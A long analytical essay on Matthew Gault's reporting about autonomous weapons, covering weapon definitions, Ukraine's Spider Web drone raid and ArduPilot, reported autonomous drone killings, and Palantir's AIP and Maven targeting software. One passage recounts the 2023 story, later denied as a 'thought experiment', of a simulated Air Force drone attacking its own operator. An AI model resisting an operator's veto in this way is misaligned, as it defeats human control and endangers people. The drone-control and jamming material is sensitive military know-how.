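# Matthew Gault's coverage of autonomous weapons and drone warfare

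## Matthew Gault's work and the meaning of "autonomous weapon"

Matthew Gault is an American journalist who writes about military technology, including drones and autonomous weapons, as well as nuclear weapons and unusual parts of the internet. He has worked for Reuters, Gizmodo, Vice's technology site Motherboard and the online technology publication 404 Media, and he co-hosts Angry Planet, a podcast about conflict. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Journalists, campaigners and diplomats often use the term more loosely, so the accuracy of some of Gault's claims depends on which meaning he intends.

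### Outlets and output

Gault's beats have hardly changed across outlets. 404 Media and Gizmodo print an identical short biography, which describes him as a writer on "weird tech, nuclear war, and video games" who has worked for Reuters, Motherboard and The New York Times. A fuller biography accompanies Gault's *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession* (2026), an Angry Planet podcast episode that the policy-education group Outrider published among its fellowship stories. It adds WIRED to the list and describes him as a freelancer who contributes regularly to 404 Media on the dark side of the internet, AI and defence technology. According to this biography, Gault created Angry Planet in partnership with Reuters and now produces and co-hosts it.

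None of these biographies gives dates for his jobs, but the events in his stories indicate some. His Vice archive includes stories from around the start of 2024 about lawmakers who misunderstood nuclear launch authority while Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin was in hospital, the crash of a B-1B bomber, and The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. He was at Gizmodo in spring 2025, when Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, texted the timing of air strikes to a group chat that included a journalist. By late 2026 he had 211 posts at 404 Media.

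Very few of those posts are about weapons that select targets. 404 Media filed one of the twelve stories on one page of the list under "autonomous weapons". Another on that page, *Data Centers Are War Targets Now*, is about war but not drones. Two more pages, with twelve stories each, have nothing on drones or autonomous weapons. Thirteen of the 36 stories are about data centres, mostly local fights over building them. The next closest story to machine autonomy is about tech workers who got large language models (the text-trained AI behind chatbots) to steer a Toyota Corolla round a car park.

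The older pages are similar. Three of the twelve Vice pieces concern bombers or nuclear weapons, and none concerns drones. The Gizmodo page lists about twenty items, including military stories on missile defence, cargo rockets, the software that ties F-35 buyers to the manufacturer, and a proposed system that would use AI-connected surveillance to identify threats and "take them down". Gault is a general reporter on technology and war who sometimes writes about drones, rather than a specialist who has covered them extensively.

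So only a few pieces are relevant. In June 2025, 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* linked the hobbyist program ArduPilot to a Ukrainian raid on Russian bomber bases. The Angry Planet episode on comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons came out on 4 March 2026. An article published on 22 October 2026 deals directly with autonomous weapons.

For *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, Gault (2026) interviewed Laurent Gisel, who heads the unit for arms and the conduct of hostilities at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The quoted phrase in the headline is Gisel's. His main worry is that software generates targets faster and armed forces strike them faster, which leaves the people who are supposed to stay in control less time to exercise it. He wants states to prohibit some categories of autonomous weapons and restrict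 others.

Gault himself writes more bluntly that "AI is already picking targets and killing people," and he gives two examples. Israel used an AI system powered by Microsoft to pick targets in Gaza, and in Ukraine AI-powered Russian drones are "deciding which humans to kill". The Gaza system is software that selects targets, but people order and carry out the strikes, however little they check its selections. A drone is itself a weapon, and the question is whether a person chose what it hit. Both raise Gisel's concern about human control, but only the drone could be an autonomous weapon under the Defense Department's definition.

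### One drone attack, five degrees of autonomy

Suppose an army wants to destroy a fuel canister beside a petrol station.

In a remote-controlled attack, a pilot flies a small first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching its camera feed. The pilot finds the canister, decides to hit it and steers the drone into it. A human makes every choice, and if jamming cuts the radio link, the attack will probably fail.

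Autopilot software takes over much of the flying. An operator sets waypoints on a map, and the program stabilises the drone and steers it from one to the next. ArduPilot works this way, according to the Ukrainian site ITC.ua. In the 2025 bomber raid, human operators controlled the drones over Russian mobile networks, and ArduPilot's standalone modes helped them cope with delays and lost connections. A person still chooses the target, though possibly only as a point on the map. If the target then moves fifty metres, a drone on autopilot alone will fly to the original point.

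Terminal guidance covers the last stretch of the flight, where the link often drops. The pilot marks the canister in the video image, and recognition software on board keeps the drone pointed at it until impact. The pilot still picks the target, though the step from following a coordinate to following an object looks large.

A semi-autonomous weapon may do much more than that. The U.S. Department of Defense, in *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023), defines it as a weapon intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Within that limit, the software may search for, identify and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and provide terminal guidance. So our drone could circle the petrol station, put boxes around four canisters on the operator's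 screen and wait for the operator to tap one. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the attack before anything is hit.

The category's boundary is not sharp, though. It includes "fire and forget" munitions, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. For these, the Department relies on tactics and procedure to maximize the chance that the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on are the selected ones. If a second canister is also in view, the operator's choice may not determine which one the munition hits.

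With an autonomous weapon system, the operator in effect tells the drone to find "fuel canisters" and launches it towards the district. People choose the kind of object, the area and the hour, but the software selects the particular canister that the drone dives at. Under the Department's glossary, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group. A weapon that a person can call off in mid-attack is still autonomous if it can select and engage targets without that person's input.

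Something close to this last case seems to have happened in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a group of Russian drones entirely beyond their operators' control, with software trained to target fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone went off course and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians and argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime.

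If that account is right, the drones were autonomous by the American definition, since no operator had selected a particular canister. But it does not support Gault's wording. He and Moffett link to the same New York Times report of 24 August 2026, and in Moffett's telling the software was looking for objects. The three people died because of an error in the flight path. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly, and the Zaporizhzhia deaths as Moffett describes them are compatible with that. "Deciding which humans to kill" would be a further step, and a worse one. (That the victims were not the target is, of course, little comfort to anyone living near a petrol station.)

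Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons are also hard to tell apart from the outside, because both could use the same airframe, camera and recognition software. The difference is whether a person picked out this canister before the drone dived, which a video of the explosion will not normally show. To find out, a reporter needs the operator's testimony, the recovered software or a document describing how the weapon works.

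### "Killer robot" and the trouble with definitions

Much of the confusion comes from the popular name. Critics call these weapons "killer robots", as the news agency AFP noted in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and the main alliance of campaign groups against them is called Stop Killer Robots. The name works well for a campaign, but it suggests an intelligent machine that hunts people. The Defense Department's definition does not mention AI or require human targets, and the directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force.

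As a result, the term "killer robot" leaves out some autonomous weapons and includes some that are not autonomous. The ICRC counts the anti-missile defences on warships as autonomous weapons already in service, because they detect and engage incoming missiles by themselves. They mostly operate in controlled settings, against clearly defined military objects, and few people would picture them on hearing the term. An FPV drone chasing a soldier across a field fits the picture far better, but it is not autonomous if a pilot is flying it.

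Governments have also disagreed about the substance of the definition. France has used a narrow one, in which a fully autonomous system can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework. The Zaporizhzhia drones would fall outside it because they searched for one fixed class of object. The British Ministry of Defence has defined an autonomous system as one that can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. These differences matter because a future ban or restriction would apply to whatever the definition covers. A state that wants few limits has a reason to prefer a definition that excludes nearly all of its own weapons.

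States have argued over the meaning of "autonomous weapon" in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS had provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft added that a system still fits the description if a human sets the parameters of the target. Without that addition, an army could launch a drone with the instruction "fuel canisters" and claim that a human had chosen the target.

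The wording continued to change in 2026. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reported that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented further changes to the draft in January. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a set of suggestions from the chair on the definition paragraph alone, dated 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session.

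The group adopted its report by consensus that week, on 4 September, as in den Bosch later told the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Shortly before the adoption, he read out how the group understood the paragraph, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He called it a "working characterization" based on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered and declined proposals based on the purpose of the design or the system's primary function. He also explained that people choose a specific group of targets only if those planning or carrying out the attack have determined the group themselves, for example a particular formation. If they name only a class, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system falls under the characterization.

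On that point the Geneva text and the American directive nearly agree, and both use the example of a formation. They differ more on capability. The Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if it "is intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone whose software could select its own targets, but which is sold and issued on the understanding that an operator always will, arguably fits both American definitions. Under the Geneva text as in den Bosch explained it, that drone is autonomous regardless of the intention. Many drones could fall into this category, because the two modes differ so little in software.

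AFP reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text "defining" these weapons, which is fair shorthand but slightly too strong. At the same session as in den Bosch's explanation, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the paragraph is descriptive and does not prejudice future understandings, and that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations. States now have a common description to argue from, but no treaty that would give it legal force. In November 2026 they agreed only to keep talking, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

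## Drones and autonomy in the Russia–Ukraine war

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones hidden in trucks parked nearby, in an operation it called Spider Web. 404 Media reported that the drones used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program for hobbyists.

The subject of that story fits Gault's coverage, but it is unconfirmed whether he wrote it. Scroll.media's *Spider's Web* summarises the story at length and credits 404 Media, but doesn't name a writer. Until a byline is confirmed, the story's merits and mistakes can be attributed only to the outlet.

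There are few confirmed pieces by Gault on drones in this war. The closest story in 404 Media's index of his work, from about August 2025, covers the US Army's tests of AI-controlled ground drones near a border with Russia. The system, called OverDrive, lets ground vehicles cross rough terrain with little human input. It is similar to the autopilot software ArduPilot and does not pick targets.

### From the truck to the airfield

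Most of the work in Spider Web came before any drone flew. Planning reportedly began more than eighteen months ahead, according to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ukrainian operatives smuggled about 150 small strike drones and 300 explosive payloads into Russia. They hid the drones in wooden cabins, which they loaded onto ordinary cargo trucks. The SBU reportedly recruited Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying, and told them to park at set times at petrol stations and roadside spots near the bases. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, so the trucks covered nearly all of the distance.

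The SBU opened the cabin roofs by remote control and launched 117 drones at the Belaya, Olenya, Ivanovo and Diaghilevo bases. (404 Media named only the first three.) Because the drones took off just outside the fences, Russian air defences had almost no time to react. The trucks then blew up, apparently to prevent Russia from recovering the equipment.

The pilots were outside Russia and used Russia's own mobile phone networks to receive video from the drones and send commands back. According to CSIS, each drone carried a webcam, a modem and a small, cheap computer such as a Raspberry Pi. Because the link has a delay, a pilot sees where the drone was a moment ago, and the correction arrives a moment later still. An unstabilised quadcopter can tip over in that time. ArduPilot deals with this by automatically holding the drone's orientation, heading and height until the next command arrives.

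CSIS presents this hardware as settled, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Scroll.media traces the modem-and-Raspberry-Pi description to Russian Telegram channels. Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, arrived at the same design by elimination. The released videos lack the static of an analogue broadcast, and no suitable satellite transmitter fits in the drone, which leaves a phone modem. Weaver is a computer security researcher who runs a company developing cheap autonomous drones, so he knows the engineering well and has a commercial interest in it.

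Weaver also gives the clearest account of how control was divided between software and pilots. ArduPilot can hold a drone at a waypoint until a new command arrives. At the last waypoint, a pilot appears to have taken over and steered at whichever aircraft was available. He infers this partly from how slowly the drones moved. They cruised at around 10 metres a second, although he thinks Ukraine used an airframe that can reach 40, and one of them landed on a bomber's wing. A careful person would fly this way over a laggy connection. The launches were also staggered, whereas autonomous drones could have launched twenty at a time and overwhelmed the defenders.

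A remark by President Zelensky supports him. According to Scroll.media, Zelensky said that the operation involved 117 drones and the same number of operators. Ukraine would not have needed one operator per drone if it had trusted software to choose the targets.

It remains uncertain whether onboard software helped with the final dive, though CSIS thinks it likely. Ukrainian teams reportedly studied retired Soviet bombers in an aviation museum to find weak points, such as fuel tanks and the pylons that hold missiles under the wings. They could have trained a recognition model on photographs of those points, and official footage shows drones hitting those places. But a pilot who had studied the same photographs would aim there too. CSIS lists "AI-enabled targeting" among the lessons of the operation, but that deserves less weight than its concession that nobody has publicly confirmed AI-assisted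 autonomous strikes.

Scroll.media goes further, reporting without naming a source that some drones that lost their signal continued along pre-set routes, and that the warhead armed itself on reaching and identifying a specific target. Following a pre-set route is ordinary autopilot behaviour. The report about the warhead, if true, could make the weapon autonomous, depending on whether a planner had chosen the particular bomber or only the type.

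404 Media was right about the software, and its headline about ArduPilot "powering" the attack is fair if readers take it to mean that ArduPilot kept the drones in the air. CSIS attributes the attack's success mainly to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics.

### What ArduPilot's makers wanted

ArduPilot began in 2007, when Chris Anderson, a former editor of Wired, launched a website for drone hobbyists and built an autopilot from a Lego Mindstorms set. Jordi Muñoz and Jason Short created the program with him. Its name comes from Arduino, the hobbyist circuit boards it first ran on.

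In the remarks quoted here, ArduPilot's founders expressed amazement at the raid but no regret. 404 Media quoted Anderson, who said the program had started in his basement 18 years before and added "Crazy", and Short, who said he "just wanted to make flying robots". Rudra's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* reproduces a post in which Anderson also wrote that ArduPilot was "destroying large parts of the Russian air force".

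In its code of conduct, however, ArduPilot (2018) commits its developers not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that use the program. The code lists modifying ArduPilot to support weapons as unacceptable behaviour, along with designing, testing or using weapons that run it. In the project's forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user asked about all the military drones that seemed to rely on these tools. Someone replied that this was regrettable and pointed to the code, which the developers had adopted by a vote.

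But the code binds only people who choose to join the development team. The maintainers can reject a contribution or ban a contributor, but they have no such power over the SBU, which only had to download the program. Scroll.media reports that Russian forces had already found remnants of ArduPilot in a captured Ukrainian "Baba Yaga", a large six-rotor drone, in February 2025. That fits what 404 Media wrote in its subheading, that the SBU's use of the software was not the first of its kind and would not be the last.

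In *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*, Hamill (2025) asked Amanda Brock, who heads the open-source industry body OpenUK, whether a government could do what the developers cannot. She compared restricting open source because of a drone attack to banning knives after a stabbing, and said that any limits should apply to particular uses of code, not to writing it. She also acknowledged that Russia could use ArduPilot just as easily.

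The knife comparison somewhat understates the danger, since a kitchen knife can't disable a strategic bomber. Brock's practical point is stronger. ArduPilot was useful in this raid because it kept small aircraft stable over a bad connection, and a drone carrying blood between hospitals, Brock's own example, needs the same thing. Nothing in the code separates the two uses. Even if the project shut down, existing copies would still work. Regulating the finished weapon, or the person who launches it, would be far easier than regulating the autopilot.

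Kelsey Atherton, a drone expert at the Center for International Policy, told 404 Media that the war's biggest drone innovation was the scale made possible by cheap aircraft with "good-enough software." On that view, ArduPilot mattered because it was free and adequate, and an army that lost access to it would be worse off for a while and then switch to something else.

### A third of the bombers?

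404 Media reports in its opening sentence that the attack wiped out a third of Russia's strategic long-range bombers. Later in the story, Short puts the share at half, but neither figure has proved accurate.

The one-third figure comes from Ukraine's security service, the SBU, which claimed 41 aircraft and said they amounted to 34 per cent of the strategic cruise-missile carriers at Russia's main airfields. Ukrainian statements alternated between "struck" and "destroyed", which are not equivalent. On the day of the raid, the Associated Press' *Ukraine destroys more than 40 military aircraft in a drone attack* (2025) also used "destroyed", but attributed the claim to a Ukrainian security official. 404 Media's opening stated the one-third figure as fact.

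The one-third figure can be checked against Weaver's estimate that Russia had about 50 Tu-95s and 50 Tu-22M3s before the raid. These two bomber types made up most of the reported losses, and a third of them would be about 33 aircraft. By 6 June, independent assessments had identified damage to 12 bombers (eight Tu-95s and four Tu-22M3s) and one An-22 transport. This was a minimum, because analysts working from images can count only visible damage.

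| Source of the count | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| SBU claim | 41 struck |
| Independent assessments, as Weaver gave them on 6 June 2025 | 13 damaged or destroyed |
| US estimate, as Hamill gave it on 11 June 2025 | about 20 hit, of which 10 wrecked |

The American estimate is the best of the later counts because it separates aircraft that Russia might repair from those it has lost. If all ten destroyed aircraft were bombers, Russia lost around a tenth of its Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s, and 404 Media's figure of one third was roughly three times too high.

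The story's broader point still holds after the correction. CSIS estimates that the drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, so the 117 that took off cost at most about $117,000. Russia built its last Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s in 1993 and cannot replace them. Even counting the trucks and a year and a half of planning, Ukraine spent astonishingly little to destroy ten bombers.

### Jamming and the last stretch of the flight

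Spider Web's pilots could rely on a phone network because Russia had not expected that use. Pilots at the front can seldom count on such an oversight. Jamming, in which a defender drowns out the radio link with noise on the same frequencies, was the main defence against wireless drones and a very effective one, according to Arms Control Wonk's *ON 'FIRMS' Ground*.

As a drone approaches a vehicle carrying a jammer, the pilot's signal gets weaker and the jammer's gets stronger. The drone also drops towards the ground, where hills and buildings block the link. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most. With terminal guidance, the pilot needs the link only long enough to mark the target. Both sides face the same jamming, so both have a reason to want terminal guidance.

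If jamming starts before the pilot has found a target to mark, terminal guidance is no use, and the drone either fails or looks for a target by itself. Better jamming therefore makes autonomous weapons more attractive, even to an army that would rather keep a person in charge.

Armies can also counter jamming by controlling drones through a cable. Since the summer of 2024, some drones have trailed a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, leaving no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Because a pilot still controls them remotely, their spread is good evidence that jamming does not push every drone towards autonomy, since at least one large force has solved the problem at short range without it.

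A cable cannot stretch across a country, so for long-range attacks Russia has turned to mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others, and has fitted the drones with cameras. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes such drones making precision strikes on Kyiv. Like a cable, a mesh network can keep a person in control, provided enough relays stay in the air.

Weaver expected Spider Web to prompt further countermeasures from both sides. Russia would need a way to switch off phone coverage around any likely target at no notice, and Ukraine could respond with drones that don't need a phone connection. He estimated that the electronics for basic autonomy would cost about $200 per drone, and thought they were nearly the same as those the Spider Web drones probably already carried. In June 2025 he wrote that Ukraine's next attack of this kind could be fully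 autonomous.

### Two reports from 2026

The first reports of such weapons came out a year later, including one about the Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, a Gizmodo article relaying The New York Times's investigation, that the Russian drone was heading for propane tanks when it hit a wall and exploded.

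According to Yildirim, Ukrainian officials recognised the drone as fully autonomous when they recovered an Nvidia computer from the debris. Nvidia identified it as a Jetson Orin, a small module that can run image recognition without a connection. The module does not prove autonomy on its own, because a drone on ordinary terminal guidance, with a target marked by a human pilot, could carry the same one. The better evidence comes from several experts consulted by the Times, who called the system experimental and said that the software, not a human commander, made the final decision to strike. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. The case for autonomy is good, but it depends on an expert reading of the wreckage and the software rather than on any Russian document or witness.

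The module raises the same problem that ArduPilot's developers faced. Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia and says they are "not designed for military purposes", but a reseller could have supplied one, and the company says it cannot track its products after a sale. Governments can put export controls on hardware, but they have no comparable way to stop people from downloading software like ArduPilot.

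The other report surfaced on 10 June 2026 and concerns Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a test described by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. By his account, ten drones entered what he called "Terminator mode". They cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers, with no human involved in the final decision.

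Kyiv has not confirmed this, and its official position is that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a human. Caution is also warranted because the claim comes from one man, who works in the industry. A drone that has cut its link sends back no video, so somebody else must have watched the attack for anyone to know whom it hit. According to Yildirim, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine recently tested self-targeting systems in Crimea without civilian casualties. His statement makes a flat denial of all such testing hard to believe, but it does not corroborate the Chasiv Yar story, which concerns another place and an earlier time.

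If Kokhanovskyy is right, Ukraine had tried autonomous drones about a year before Spider Web and still gave every drone in that raid its own pilot. One possible reason is that the SBU had a working phone link and needed nothing else. Another is that, after eighteen months of preparation, it did not want to let experimental software choose which aircraft to attack.

Outsiders could examine wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. The evidence for Kokhanovskyy's account of Chasiv Yar is much weaker, but the targets there were people. His is therefore the report that fits Gault's phrase about Russian drones "deciding which humans to kill", although the drones he described were Ukrainian.

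## AI software that proposes strikes for a human to approve

The drones in Kokhanovskyy's account chose their targets at the end of a flight. Software can also shape an attack much earlier, by finding the target and drafting a plan for a person to approve. Such a program is a decision-support system, which means that a human expert can accept or reject its suggestions. It isn't a weapon, so the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons don't cover it, even when a strike begins with its suggestion.

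In April 2023, Gault wrote about such a program, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which Peter Thiel's data company Palantir had just introduced. AIP runs LLMs such as GPT-4 on a customer's private network. Straight Arrow News' *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks* dates the launch video to 25 April, and Vice published *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars But Says It Will Be Totally Ethical* the next day. Gault's authorship is certain here, unlike for the ArduPilot story, because the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, reprinted excerpts under his byline as *Palantir claims applying generative AI to warfare is "ethical"* (2023).

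### The tank in eastern Europe

The video follows a fictional operator who monitors military activity in eastern Europe. AIP alerts the operator that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces, and the operator types a request for more details. AIP then brings up satellite pictures and runs an object-detection model that finds a tank, according to *A military chatbot can create battle plans*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's account of the same demonstration. The operator asks which enemy units are in the region, and the AI guesses a likely formation. When the operator wants better pictures, AIP sends an MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, whose camera shows a Soviet-designed T-80.

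AIP has mostly gathered information until the operator asks for three ways to attack the tank. The chatbot offers an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery or Javelin anti-tank missiles, and AIP sends the options up the chain of command. It also checks whether the troops nearby have enough Javelins. Gault writes that the AI will also "automate the jamming systems". According to the newsletter TheTechOasis, the commander requests the jamming of enemy communications, and a tactical team then sets off.

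In the scenario Gault recounts, the three options that reach the commander are all attacks on the same tank. The operator neither picked the target nor drafted the plans. The commander can refuse to attack, but the list doesn't include that option or the option of watching the tank for another day.

### Approval as a formality

Gault grants that AIP keeps a human in the loop because a person must approve the attack, but he objects that the people in the video do little except ask a chatbot questions and approve its answers. He argues that drones had already made it easier to kill from a great distance by pushing a button, and that Palantir wants to automate more of the work and further distance people from the attacks they order.

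Commanders have always chosen from options that somebody else prepared, but a commander can ask a captain how she knows that a tank is hostile, and she will be in trouble if she made it up. The video does show a person asking for each step, but when one program raises the alarm, names the enemy and writes the plans, the person approving them may have nothing independent to check them against. Gault doesn't spell this out, but his objection depends on it, because approving a plan is only a formality if the approver has no good way of finding out that it is wrong.

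A veto could also fail because the machine resists it. *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, a June 2023 story in Vice, described an Air Force drone that had supposedly attacked its operator in a simulation. Vice was Gault's outlet, but the story may or may not be his. By the next morning the editors had put "kills" in quotation marks and added the Air Force's denial that it had run any such simulation. They also reported that their source, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, now said he "misspoke" and had described a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

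Gault's other technical worry about AIP is that LLMs invent facts. He points out that Palantir was offering a controlled place to run existing models, not a model of its own. The video showed three open-source models with between 3 and 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These were small even then, and current models are far more capable. But an invented fact could still do damage at several points in the demonstration. Overcounting Javelins would send a team out with too few missiles, and a wrong guess about the enemy formation could make one parked tank look like the start of an invasion.

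This worry still applies to better models, because plausible errors are harder to catch than obvious ones, and Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that AI mistakes now often take the form of plausible but false outputs. Gault cites a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of talking to a chatbot, which another startup had built on a model from EleutherAI, the makers of one of the models in the video. But a companion chatbot's effect on a vulnerable person provides very little evidence about whether a planning tool will miscount missiles.

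### Palantir's answer

Palantir had been making an ethical case for military AI before Gault wrote. Six days before the video, its chief technology officer called the "effective and ethical" deployment of AI, including LLMs, one of the most important subjects facing the Defense Department in his *Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* (Sankar, 2023).

According to Gault, about half of the video covers controls. AIP runs inside classified networks and on devices that troops carry near the front. Customers decide what each model can see and do. AIP keeps a secure digital record of operators' actions, and Palantir presents these features as crucial for reducing legal and ethical risks.

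The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also asked Palantir what human rights checks it makes when it applies generative AI to conflicts. The Centre's *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts* records that a spokesperson answered with the company's published approach to AI ethics, which treats AI "as a tool among other tools of varying sophistication". Palantir added that companies whose technology plays a part in lethal force have a responsibility to understand and confront the ethical concerns, and that this responsibility grows as the technology becomes more embedded in important decisions.

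Gault concluded that Palantir is selling "the illusion of safety and control". That is too harsh on the question of permissions. A model with no authority to switch on a jammer cannot jam anything by mistake, even if it hallucinates, and a good record lets investigators reconstruct who approved what. But neither control addresses whether the target is really a T-80, or whether anyone looked carefully at the picture before approving the strike. Those were Gault's complaints, and he is right that the video answers them with "frameworks" and "guardrails" rather than solutions.

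Palantir's description of AI as one tool among others also understates its role, because this software, unlike a rifle, suggests whom to shoot. The company partly concedes this when it says its responsibility increases as its software moves closer to the decision.

In Palantir's sales video, the alert is correct, the tank is really there, and nobody has a reason to say no. The company's later advertising is similar. Its main video for TITAN, a truck-mounted system that processes intelligence and helps the US Army find targets, shows the places soldiers might use it as desert, forest, tundra and a ruined city, all without people. Viewers can learn from these videos what the software is for, but not how often it is wrong or what an operator does when it is.

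The digital record would be much better evidence because it could show how many proposals operators rejected and how long they spent on each one. Gault's argument would look weak if they rejected one in ten after several minutes' thought, and very strong if they approved everything within seconds. Palantir's customers would have to release those figures, and armies rarely publish such data.

### Do people overrule the software?

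Without those records, the best evidence comes from experiments. People using such software can make two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, which means relying on software more than its accuracy justifies, either by acting on bad advice or by missing something because no alert came. The other is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting the software's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

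Kahn and colleagues looked for both in May 2025 among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries, similar in age and education, who had done the same task. They thought the result could go either way, because officers under time pressure might rely too much on the machine, but West Point also teaches its cadets about AI and its limits.

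The cadets did better than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This is evidence that people using such a system don't inevitably approve whatever it proposes.

This evidence is limited, though. The cadets took the survey for a few bonus points and spent a median of 12 minutes on it, and no lives depended on their answers. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the training from the kind of person who goes to West Point, and the researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

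The order of events matters even more, because each cadet had formed an opinion before the advice arrived, while the operator in Palantir's video asks the software first and has no earlier opinion for the advice to contradict. An army could copy the experiment's design by making operators label the object before AIP shows its own label. This would probably catch some errors, but it would also use some of the time the army bought the software to save.

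More accurate software doesn't remove the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program gets 10 of every 100 proposals wrong and a wary operator catches eight of them, so that two bad strikes go ahead. A better program gets only two wrong, but its operator has stopped checking and catches neither. The result is again two bad strikes. (These numbers are invented, and in practice the better program might well come out ahead, but by less than its accuracy alone would suggest.)

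Gault doesn't consider the opposite mistake of overruling a computer that is right, which can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule encouraging people to overrule their computers more often would not have prevented the shootdown.

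Kahn and colleagues also question a well-known example of approval as a formality. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge the targets that a program called Lavender suggested in Gaza. They think this was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the important human decision came earlier, when somebody set that threshold. This is arguably a worse problem for the human in the loop, because an operator could check every name carefully against a low threshold and still approve many mistakes.

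### Maven and the war with Iran

Palantir's targeting software, previously shown in a video, has since been used in war. The Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Much of this is computer vision and data integration, so Gault's complaint about chatbots that make things up applies less directly than his complaint about human approval.

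The defence publication Janes understood from Palantir's representatives in May 2026 that parts of the software behind Maven can be automated to the point where a human approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, told Janes that a human remains in the loop but that the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military". This is close to the role Gault described with alarm three years earlier, and Palantir now presents the flexibility as an advantage.

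Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made the process sound even quicker, describing what happens after somebody finds a target as "Left click, right click". The quotation is second-hand, from Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026), a blog post that seems to reproduce a news report.

Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven's help, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 presumably spent their days moving data between systems, work that few would miss, but some of them might also have noticed mistakes.

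In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. This shows how much American commanders rely on the system, but not how many of its proposals they rejected, which is the number needed to test Gault's argument. Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Without such a rule, the records that Palantir advertises may stay with the people whose decisions they document.

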